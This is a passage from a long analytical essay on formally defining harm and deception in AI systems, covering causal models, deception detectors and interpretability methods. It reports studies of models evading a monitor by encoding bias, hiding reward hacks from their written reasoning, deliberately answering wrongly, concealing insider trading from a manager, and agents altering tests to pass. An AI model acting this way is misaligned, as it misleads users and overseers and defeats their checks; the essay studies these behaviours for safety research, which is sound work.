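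He restores some stability by ranking possible situations by how normal they are and ignoring any that are less normal than what actually happened. An added variable can then change the answer only from yes to no. In the example, the verdict of harm depends on imagining a user who gets no answer and does not look elsewhere. If that situation is abnormal enough to ignore, adding R no longer changes the verdict, but the assistant is excused because other sources are equally bad. "Normal" may also mean usual or proper, so the ranking can introduce another value judgement.

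### Whether verdicts survive abstraction

Ideally, a verdict reached in a simple model would always hold in the detailed model it simplifies. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines several kinds of causal abstraction, in which a simple model and a detailed one agree about the effects of interventions. The paper leaves open how claims about actual causes carry over from one model to another.

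The forum example shows that they need not carry over. If A is limited to a wrong answer or none, the models with and without R give the same results for every intervention on A and D. The smaller model is therefore an abstraction of the larger under one of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, if nobody intervenes on R. But the assistant's answer is a cause of the illness only in the larger model. The smaller model does not meet Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition, strong abstraction, because it cannot represent the effect of setting R directly.

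*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2024) gives a partial guarantee that causes found in simplified models are also causes in the full system. Its method uses two simplified models. The first contains only some of the system's runs, and the method searches it for a run in which the suspected cause and the failure both occur and another in which neither does. The second contains all the system's runs and possibly more, and the method uses it to check that the cause leads to the failure in every sufficiently similar run. The guarantee holds if both steps succeed. The method traced failures in a simulated car, a lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot to early bad decisions by their controllers, and was several orders of magnitude faster than a direct search. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025)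 extends the idea to systems that involve chance, provided the simplified model preserves the facts that the causal test holds fixed.

This is the guarantee an accident investigator needs. But the method may miss causes, so finding none in the simplified models does not show that the system has none. A safety proof needs the opposite guarantee, that a system with no harm in the simplified model has none in the detailed one.

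Merging values can also lose information. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) considers merging aspirin doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg into the single value "treated". The merger is sound if each person would have the same outcome at all four doses. Lumpability requires only that the outcome probabilities be the same. The gentle and risky treatments lead to death with the same probability, so a level that merges them into "treated" is lumpable and gives the exact probability of death. But with the hidden traits described earlier, 32 per cent of patients would survive one of the treatments and not the other, and only the risky treatment does any harm. A level can therefore have exact laws and still be too coarse to show whether anyone was harmed in the counterfactual sense. Interventionist harm can still be stated after the merger, because it uses only the probabilities.

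### Which parts of the definition have laws

The outcome variable and the causal model can belong to a lawful level if the outcome is narrow enough. For example, the amount of a drug in the blood and the risk of liver damage both depend on dose, body weight and kidney function in ways that pharmacologists can measure. These relations hold over known ranges with known errors, as a proof requires. They do not determine how an individual patient would have fared on another dose, so counterfactual harm also requires assumptions about how one person's possible outcomes are related.

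No measurement of the patient determines the default or the utility. Records can show what doctors usually do, and surveys can show what people prefer, but someone must still decide whether the usual treatment is the right comparison and how many months of nausea are as bad as a small risk of death. Someone must also choose the harm aversion λ and the causal paths, which measurement doesn't determine either.

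Since harms in general are unlikely to share laws of their own, it is better to state the laws in terms of doses, blood levels and injuries first, and then calculate harm from the results. Changing the default or the utility then changes only the final calculation. This approach works well for overdoses, but less well for distress or a loss of independence, where the outcome variable is itself partly a judgement about how well someone's life is going, and where there may also be no level of description at which laws hold.

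### Whether harm can be completely specified

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a system's specification. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about that classification, and the mutual information I(O; I) is the part that the specification removes. The theorem states that if something outside the system determines what counts as harm, then

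I(O; I) < H(O).

In the proof sketch, O contains information that is not in I, because O is external to the system. But a complete specification would require I to determine O fully, which is a contradiction.

The second step is correct, but the first assumes the conclusion. A system can contain a full copy of a standard that comes from outside it. If a regulator defines harm as prescribing any of twelve listed combinations of drugs, a developer can copy the list into the specification, and I(O; I) then equals H(O). Young compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about its territory. This is true of most maps because territories are detailed, but the theorem makes no assumption about how detailed harm is.

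Even if the theorem were sound, it would not rule out proofs of safety, because a specification can be incomplete and still exclude all harm. Suppose 10 per cent of possible actions are harmful, and a cautious system blocks all of them along with an equal number of harmless ones. The system never causes harm, but its specification captures only 57 per cent of the information about harm. A second system blocks no harmless actions but allows 1 per cent of the harmful ones. Its specification captures 98 per cent of the information. Young proposes this percentage as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning better alignment, but here it ranks the less safe system higher.

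The paper's argument about disagreement is more persuasive. When a hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, people differ over which choice does less harm, even if they agree on every medical fact. Young calls this kind of ambiguity *semantic entropy* and conjectures that no amount of data can remove it. That seems plausible for triage, since more data about injuries would not determine how to compare them. But the hospital can still adopt an exact written rule, and people who disagree with it will at least know what it is.

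## How to state deception, and what goes wrong

A definition of deception does not have to specify how good or bad each outcome is for the person concerned, so it avoids one source of disagreement over how to define harm. But it has to mention beliefs, and usually intentions, and nobody can observe either directly.

### A definition in three clauses

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues set out a formal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, built it into a program that checks simple games for deception. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

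1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition applies to a *causal game*, a causal model in which some variables are agents' decisions and others are the payoffs that the agents try to maximise. An agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Belief and intention can both be tested from behaviour, without looking inside the agents. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true and would have acted differently on observing φ to be false. It intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is why it prefers its policy to some alternative. If the agent would be willing to switch to the alternative were the outcome guaranteed to happen anyway, it intended the outcome.

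In the main example, S holds a position that T may attack. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which, but T sees only whether S defends or retreats. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and nothing otherwise. S gets 2 points if T does not attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

| S's strength and action | S's points if T holds back | S's points if T attacks |
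|---|---|---|
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |
| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 |

In equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because T would attack. When T sees S defend, holding back is the right choice nine times in ten.

Suppose S is weak, defends, and is not attacked. T would also have held back if it had observed that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak, so T believes that S is strong, which is false. To test S's intention, we compare its policy of always defending with the honest policy of retreating when weak. If T were certain not to attack, the honest policy would give S 3 points in every game, whereas always defending gives only 2 when S is weak. S would then switch to the honest policy, so it intended to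 prevent the attack. S has observed that it is weak and defends regardless, so it does not believe that it is strong, and all three clauses hold.

By the same test, S does not believe that it is weak either, because it would act the same way if it were strong. This is odd but harmless, since the third clause requires only that S not share T's belief. The clause also distinguishes an ignorant assistant from an indifferent one. Suppose an assistant persuades a vegetarian to take a capsule, and neither of them knows that it contains gelatine. If the assistant would have warned her on finding out, it counts as believing that the capsule is free of gelatine, so it has not deceived her. It has deceived her if it would have recommended the capsule anyway.

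The test of intention is less robust because it depends on the alternative policy chosen for comparison, much as harm depends on a default. If the alternative is always retreating, S does not count as intending to prevent the attack. Even if T never attacked, S would average 2.9 points by always defending and 2.1 by always retreating, so it would have no reason to switch.

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks every possible state of a game, so its results are exact, but it only works for tiny games. They used it during training as a *shield*, which rejects any new policy that fails the check and keeps the best honest one found so far. They compared this with a method that removes S's influence on T's decision. Both methods produced honest agents in the attack game. In a second game, S reported a number on which T then bet, and in one round out of ten S could profit from a false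 report. The shielded agent learned to report truthfully, but the agent without influence learned nothing, because influencing T was its only way to earn points. Similarly, removing a medical assistant's influence on its users would prevent it from informing them as well as from deceiving them.

Both behavioural tests refer to what an agent would have done in other circumstances, so deception in this sense is a hyperproperty.

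### Definitions that leave out intention

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, define deception without referring to intention, adapting a definition from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the signaller, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the signaller's own. They contrast this *functional* definition with a *semantic* one, under which deceiving means making a false statement. Some ordinary cases count as deception under some of the three definitions but not others.

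| Case | Semantic | Ward and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model invents a citation because it lacks the real one | Yes | No | No |
| A salesman misleads a buyer with a true statement | No | Yes | Yes |
| A user does not believe a lie | Yes | No | No |
| A user believes a would-be lie that happens to be true | No | No | Yes |

The functional definition alone could count the first case as deception, because an invented citation may impress a user and so benefit the model by accident. Chen and colleagues count such an error as deception only if it also becomes more likely when it benefits the model, recurs reliably in similar contexts, and changes what the receiver believes and does. By the same standard, they exclude most of what philosophers call *bullshit*, talk produced with indifference to the truth, unless training has reinforced it because of its effects on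 listeners. Ward's definition excludes less, because an assistant that is indifferent to the truth but intends to influence a user's decision can deceive her the first time it speaks.

Testers can measure all three features by experiment, which is an advantage over arguing about whether a machine has intentions. But the definition still depends on the signaller's belief, so someone has to find out what the system believes. Taken literally, it even excludes the stick insect, a standard example of deception in biology, because the insect has no such belief.

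### Reflexes and strategies

If developers had a reliable *deception detector*, a method that flags when an AI system is deceiving someone, they could use it during safety tests or after release. To find out whether a detector works, they need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples do not yet exist. They adapt three levels of deception from research on animals:

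- *Passive* deception is part of what something is, like the stick insect's camouflage.
- *Conditioned* deception is a fixed or learned response to a cue. An opossum plays dead when threatened, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before.
- *Tactical* deception happens because of its effect on another mind. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe her and fold.

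Smith and colleagues want a detector for tactical deception because a system that deceives this way could adapt to defeat ordinary tests. Flattery may also mislead users, but developers can measure it in conversations and train it away.

Labelling a case as conditioned or tactical requires knowing what would happen if the target's beliefs were different. If the dog keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss an AI system that summarised loan applications for a second copy of the model, which then decided on them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The system learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned this concealment or just acquired a habit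 of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit more likely because the training task was so narrow, but it's impossible to tell from the summaries alone.

Ward's definition does not separate these possibilities cleanly either. Training may select a policy of always defending because defending prevents attacks, and the agent then defends by reflex. Whether that agent intends to prevent attacks depends on whether we count changes to its policy during training or only changes it could make in the moment.

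### Role-play and changed beliefs

Language models readily play characters, which further complicates the labels. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a scenario in which the model guards a secret facility under the White House. The model's instructions mention a breach that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that it was, but added narration about the guard's posture and unblinking gaze. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, since the narration suggests it was writing fiction.

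When several Google models were asked whether they would expect to meet such instructions in real use, the larger and newer ones judged most MASK scenarios far less plausible than instructions written by real users. When asked to guess who would write the MASK instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. The questions themselves may have made the model suspicious, so its answers don't prove that it had noticed the scenario was fictional while playing the guard.

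In a different test, the prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that the right answer would help the user make a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it did so to disrupt the user's plan. A system that intended to trick the user would be unlikely to confess immediately, but Gemma may have been trying to deceive the user and lacked the skill to keep quiet about it.

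Instructions can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to make Gemini give up this claim, whereas an invitation to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the original instruction changed its belief. If so, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake, even though it seems like a lie when we compare it with the model's usual statement that it is Gemini.

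### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. The simplest is to detect *known falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, instead of the intent to deceive. Known falsehoods are easier to elicit, and if a model has been misleading the tester with true statements, follow-up questions could force it to lie outright. But the tester still has to know what the model believes, whether it is playing a role, and whether the question changed its belief.

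A second source of labels is the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that it writes before it answers. If the reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, the label is usually clear, but the model may also deceive without writing the plan down. A detector tested only on written plans may have learned to recognise the writing rather than the deception. Future models may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down, or may write it in code.

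Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which penalties reached the model's written reasoning. The researchers were studying *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut that its developers did not intend. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions. Anyone who labelled hacks from the reasoning would have missed the unmentioned ones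 and might have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer. Reward hacking need not involve deception, but labels for deception that come from written reasoning have the same weakness.

The third workaround is to train a belief into the model, for example by fine-tuning it on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, so that the tester will know what the model believes. But fine-tuning sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if it is implausible, so the tester has to check. Asking the model no longer works as a check if further training teaches it to hide the belief. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect more than what a model asserts. For example, a model trained to believe that the user is a woman may write to the user differently even while it refuses to reveal the belief.

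Testers could instead study agents that take real actions, such as programming agents that alter a test to pass it. These agents provide better evidence because their actions can contradict their assertions. But actions also have more possible explanations, and today's agents may not deceive tactically in natural settings. The remaining option is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might work. But a developer who wants to halt a release because of an alarm has to show that the detector works on strategic deception, which requires the examples that testers lack.

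### When talk of belief is justified

All these difficulties involve deciding what a system believes. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes the *intentional stance* as predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. Some philosophers hold that a belief also requires an internal structure that represents what the agent believes.

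Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful because it suggests how bears might behave as the climate changes. In "Real Patterns", Dennett argued more generally that a pattern is real if it can be described more briefly than by listing all the details, even if the description contains some errors.

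When we call an assistant deceptive, we are therefore making a claim at a level of description whose variables are beliefs, goals and actions. The claim is useful if these variables have regularities of their own. For people and animals they often do, and if we know two of the three, we can usually guess the third reasonably well. A dog that wants food and believes a sausage is unattended will probably take the sausage. The regularities leave some details open. If someone says he left his keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but we can still predict that he won't look for it at the office.

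Smith and colleagues give three reasons why this works less well for language models. A model's apparent beliefs change easily with the context. Its goals are uncertain, whereas we can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate. And in a plain conversation, a model's only actions are its statements, so no separate action shows which of two contradictory statements it believes.

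We can make the first reason more precise with the test for a lawful level. If we group a model's states by what it seems to believe and want, the states in each group should lead to the same behaviour with about the same probability. Gemini made claims that contradicted information it had or would give elsewhere, both when it played the guard and when it was instructed that it was Qwen. A group called "lying" that includes both cases fails the test, because an invitation to drop the role changes the guard's behaviour almost every time, while the claim to be Qwen is much harder to change. Adding a variable for how real the model takes the situation to be might fix this, just as separating informed from misinformed users did in the earlier example. But researchers do not yet know how to measure that variable reliably, or how many others they would need.

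### Patterns without a common cause

A pattern in a model's behaviour need not come from a single mechanism. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is a lookup table, with a stored response to every question. Some of the responses may be lies by any behavioural standard. But the table stores each response separately, and nothing about the storage distinguishes the lies from the rest, so a detector could not learn to find new lies by examining how known ones are stored. Someone who already knew the right answers could still catch the lies. A table that covered every conversation would be impossibly large, so the example shows only that consistent behaviour without a shared cause is logically possible.

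Chess programs are a more realistic case. In a *discovered attack*, a player moves one piece to open a line of attack for another. A program may make such moves often enough for an opponent to prepare for them. Yet it may have no component for discovered attacks, because it searches possible continuations at each turn and picks the best. The opponent can correctly expect discovered attacks, but an engineer looking for their cause might find only the general search. Deception could be similar if a system arrived at it anew each time it worked out how to reach a goal.

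Smith and colleagues do not think current language models work like this chess program. They note that today's models usually need written reasoning to carry out a complicated deception, which gives detectors something consistent to find. Experiments would have to show whether any internal signal is equally consistent, and therefore whether researchers can map deception onto a network's activations. A behavioural specification does not depend on such a signal, but without a shared internal cause, someone would have to check the specification from behaviour.

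### What behaviour reveals about a world model

Bellot and colleagues prove how much an observer can learn from an AI's behaviour under favourable conditions. They assume that the AI acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the action that scores highest under that model. They also assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it. The observer sees those effects and knows what payoff the AI is trying to maximise.

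The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, P and Q. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40 per cent of patients have a certain pressure. The AI then has to treat people who take a second drug that sets everyone's pressure to that value. Two possible models, A and B, fit all the original data but give opposite advice.

| Treatment | Good outcomes in the original data | With the second drug, in model A | With the second drug, in model B |
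|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Q | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models divide patients into five equally common kinds. Two already have the relevant pressure, so the data show how they respond to each treatment at that pressure. Nobody has observed the other three at that pressure. In model A, none of these three would do well on P, and two would do well on Q. In model B, all three would do well on P, and none would do well on Q. The AI prefers Q in the original setting with either model, but an observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose in the new one.

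Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out an action. If outcomes are simply good or bad and the observer has no further information about the patient, the AI will certainly not choose P under a new condition z if

Pr(z and a good outcome under Q) + Pr(z and a bad outcome under P) > 1.

Both probabilities come from the original data. In the example they are 0.4 and 0.2, so the condition fails. Neither can exceed the share of patients who already had the pressure in question, so the condition could hold only if more than half of the patients had it. Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range of possible models. If the observer knows that something about a variable has changed but not how, they can never rule out any action.

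The theorem matters for deception because developers worry about conditions that are rare in testing, such as the absence of oversight. If z is "nobody will check", a system that behaves well under supervision may have a model of the world that leads to honesty when z holds, or one that leads to deception. Testers can get better evidence by creating convincing versions of z, though the MASK results suggest that this is hard.

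The assumption about payoffs is an even greater obstacle. The bounds widen if the AI pursues a goal of its own that merely resembles the one its developers measure, and they disappear if nothing is known about how the two goals are related. But a hidden goal is what developers fear in a strategic deceiver. Even when the AI's goal is known, some of its beliefs remain uncertain. Bellot and colleagues show that an AI's own estimate of the harm it causes can be inferred from its behaviour only to within a range, and that no behaviour can prove that an AI considers its decisions unfair, in the sense that a person would have fared differently as a member of another group.

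These results limit how Ward's definition can be used in practice. His tests for belief and intention depend on what an agent would do if it observed something else or if an outcome were certain. In a small game, a program can calculate this for every state. For a deployed assistant, developers have to run experiments, which provide evidence about the conditions they tried.

### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

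Suppose a machine tosses one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and conceal the fact. The two coins are independent, and the machine does not choose concealment for its effect on anyone, but someone who saw only those announcements would call it deceitful. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses this example to distinguish output that looks deceptive from a mechanism that produces such output because it misleads. The paper then describes four mistaken inferences from the output to the mechanism, and tests them on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose probabilities for each possible answer can be inspected.

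One mistake is to treat a model's later report as evidence of an earlier belief. In some experiments, a researcher asks a model to choose a secret option, then interprets changes in its answers as lies or drifting beliefs. Shkolnikov told each model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state in every run and could not have held a different secret in each. Its later answers were still spread across the ten options. When the instructions named the secret option, the models later gave it about 99.9 per cent of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared.

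A model may also give a false answer to which it assigned a lower probability than the true one. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, after discarding the least likely ones. Shkolnikov gave models factual records, such as a log with seven warnings, and asked yes-or-no questions about them. When the false answer remained available after the discarding step, about one in five sampled answers was false, and some false answers occurred when the true answer was more probable. The false answer remained available in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. To tell whether a false answer was the more probable one or was sampled by chance, an experimenter has to compare the two answers' probabilities before sampling. This distinction does not excuse the system, since the false answer misinforms the user either way.

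Even a model that prefers the false answer may simply be mistaken, so the next experiment varied whether a lie could work. The model played a trading system that had acted on a confidential tip and now had to report to its manager, Amy, who already knew about the tip in one version but not in the other. When she did not know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. The comparison comes close to Ward's test of intention because it changes only whether concealment can achieve anything. It is the best evidence in the study that the prospect of misleading someone can affect a model's answer.

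The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively phrased questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively phrased ones. A description in terms of what Amy knows and what the model reports leaves out the phrasing, so from it one could predict that concealment is more likely when Amy doesn't know, but not how much more likely. A proof would need a bound that covered every phrasing, and nobody has tested more than a few.

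Goals predicted concealment even less well. When concealment protected the trading system's gains, telling it to maximise returns increased concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. When concealment would forfeit those gains, the same instruction still increased it by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen, although models pursuing the stated goal should have concealed less. Shkolnikov treats these figures as exploratory because checks suggested that the models had not represented the payoffs reliably.

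His last experiment examines where a deceptive strategy comes from. One set of instructions gave the model a goal and a reason to conceal the tip, while another also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The increase remained large when the models reasoned first. In these tests, much of the concealment came from the instructions. This does not show that models cannot devise such strategies, and even without the tactic a model may reproduce one from its training data. Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment he knows of has shown a deceptive objective to be the model's own.

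A safety property need not specify where the model's strategy came from, because a user who acts on a false report is misled whether the source was the prompt, the training data or the model's own planning. The origin matters more for the remedy, since deleting an instruction may remove a tactic that came from the prompt but will not remove one that the model can work out again from its goal.

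## How to tie a high-level property to the workings of a neural network

Behavioural tests provide evidence about deception only in the conditions tested. If researchers knew which part of a network carries a variable such as "the assistant believes this claim", they might predict what the assistant will say in untested conditions. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks compute their outputs, look for such parts. Causal abstraction, which relates a simple causal model to a detailed one, is one precise account of what it means to find such a part.

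### Two models and a map

The detailed model here is the network. Its variables are *activations*, the numbers that its units pass on while it processes an input. The simple model has a few variables whose meaning people can follow. A map τ turns each state of the network into a state of the simple model, and a second map ω does the same for interventions. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i under consideration,

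τ(network after i) = simple model after ω(i).

On the left, we change the network, run it and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the change first and then run the simple model. Meshing requires this kind of agreement when the system runs undisturbed, and causal abstraction also requires it when someone changes a variable partway through.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses an example from psychology. A child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. If we code each object as 0 or 1, the input is four numbers, x₁ to x₄. In the simple model, B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and C, the answer, is 1 if B₁ = B₂.

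The network has no unit for "match". For the first pair, its first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

If the objects match, both units are 0. If they differ, one unit is 1 and the other is 0. These two units are therefore already an equality test, and h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. Let a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄. The remaining layers then compute

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

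| First pair | Second pair | a | b | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 0 | 0 | 0 | Alike |
| Match | Differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Differ | Match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Differ | Differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Alike |

The map τ sets B₁ to 1 when h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 when h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 when y = 0. To test it, we run the network on (1, 1, 0, 1), where the first pair matches and the second differs, so the answer is "not alike". We then run it on an input whose first pair is (1, 0), copy h₁ and h₂ from that run into the first run, and let the first run finish. Now a = 1 and b = 1, so y = 0 and the answer becomes "alike". The same change in the simple model sets B₁ to 0 and leaves B₂ at 0, so C becomes 1, which matches the network. Researchers call this kind of swap an *interchange intervention*, and the table shows that the two models agree for every one.

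The simple model and the network do not agree for every change to the activations. If we set both h₁ and h₂ to 1, which no input can do, the map labels the first pair as matching. When the second pair differs, the simple model outputs "not alike", but y is 0 and the network outputs "alike". This disagreement doesn't matter if people can influence the network only through its inputs, but it could matter to a developer who edits activations to correct a model's behaviour.

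### Why the definition had to be tightened

An earlier definition, *exact transformation*, let researchers choose the map between states and the map between interventions separately. Beckers and Halpern showed that this made the definition too easy to satisfy. One of their examples uses two versions of a model with two variables, each either 0 or 1. We can interpret the variables as whether an assistant believes a claim and whether it asserts the claim. In the first version, the assistant asserts whatever it believes. In the second, unrelated background factors determine the belief and the assertion.

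Suppose we can intervene on the first version only by setting the belief, and on the second only by setting both variables to the same value. If we match "set the belief to 1" with "set both to 1", and likewise for 0, the two versions always agree. Each therefore counts as an exact transformation of the other, even though the assistant's beliefs control its assertions in only one of them, and an honesty property depends on that difference.

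Beckers and Halpern require the map between states to determine which interventions correspond, so nobody can pair interventions to suit a conclusion. The models must also agree for every assignment of probabilities to the background conditions. Under the older definition, two unrelated models could count as transformations of each other if one background condition had probability 1 and no real interventions were allowed. Every state of the simple model must also correspond to some state of the detailed one, because otherwise the simple model could contain behaviour that the detailed one lacks. Their strictest version, *constructive abstraction*, also gives each simple variable its own separate group of detailed variables, as B₁ has h₁ and h₂.

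Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report that there is still no consensus about which version of causal abstraction suits which situation. They add a stricter version, which requires each mechanism of the simple model to match a particular piece of the detailed model, not just that the two models respond to interventions in the same way overall. They leave open how often typical examples would meet this requirement.

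### Variables spread across many units

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. For example, the sum of two units' activations might encode a variable, so neither activation alone is enough to determine it. Researchers therefore apply an *alignment map*, which rewrites the activations in new coordinates without losing any information. Here, one coordinate could be the sum of the two activations and another their difference.

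When researchers trained a network on the pairs task, they could not find B₁ and B₂ in separate groups of units, as Geiger and colleagues report. Rotating the coordinates was enough to reveal them. The researchers had used *distributed alignment search*, which works as follows:

1. Choose a simple model, and decide how many of the new coordinates each of its variables will get.
2. Run the network on two inputs, and rewrite the activations of one layer with the alignment map.
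3. Copy the coordinates for one variable from the second run into the first, convert back to ordinary activations, and let the network finish.
4. Compare its answer with the simple model's prediction for the same swap, and adjust the map to reduce the errors.

The score is the share of swaps on new test inputs for which the network's answer matches the prediction. It depends on both the network and how flexible the alignment map is.

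### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
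- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why the theorem holds. If a layer preserves the whole input, a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from that layer, even if the network never does. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, so the computation that the researcher attributes to the network takes place in the map.

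The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can be learned. On the pairs task, rotations matched a trained network well in its early layers but much worse in its third. Flexible non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network does the computation. They also scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

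The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The simple model had one inner variable, for the order in which the names appear. Pythia is a family of openly available language models, and only the larger two of the four sizes tested learned the task. Yet the flexible maps scored almost perfectly on all four sizes when the weights were random. These results extend beyond the cases the theorem covers, because networks with random weights do not meet its fifth condition.

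Suppose someone proposes a simple model in which an assistant has a variable for "intends to mislead", trains a flexible map from the network's activations to that variable, and gets a score of 99 per cent. The score alone is no evidence that the assistant has such a variable, because a network with random weights might score just as high. At a minimum, the researcher would have to train the same kind of map on a random network and report the difference in scores. They would also need reliable labels for deceptive and honest cases, which testers lack.

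A low score also doesn't show that the variable is absent. One of the algorithms for the pairs task copies the first object into an inner variable. Every type of map scored only about 50 per cent for this algorithm, but further experiments suggested that the network carried the information and that the maps were too small to extract it. A developer therefore can't certify that a network has no deception variable because a search failed to find one.

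### Spurious features under linear maps

Allowing only linear maps, which compute each new coordinate as a weighted sum of the activations, is not a sufficient precaution. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. A *parasite feature* links one direction in the activations that distinguishes the inputs with another that controls the output, although the network never connects them.

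For example, suppose a network computes two numbers, u and v. u is 1 if the user mentions money and −1 if she doesn't, and no later part of the network uses it. v determines the answer, which is true if v is negative and false if v is positive. On every ordinary input v = −0.5, so the network answers truthfully.

A linear map can replace u and v with their sum and their difference. For a conversation that doesn't mention money, the sum is −1.5 and the difference is −0.5. For one that does, the sum is 0.5. If we copy the second sum into the first conversation and keep the difference, we get u = 0 and v = 0.5, so the answer becomes false. If we instead copy the first sum into the second conversation, v becomes −1.5 and the answer stays true. The experiment seems to show that mentioning money makes the network lie, although u never affects an answer in normal operation.

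Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also deliberately invented a rule that no competent model of English would follow, in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the next verb is singular or plural, so that "the woman" would take "are". They found a map under which Pythia seemed to follow this rule.

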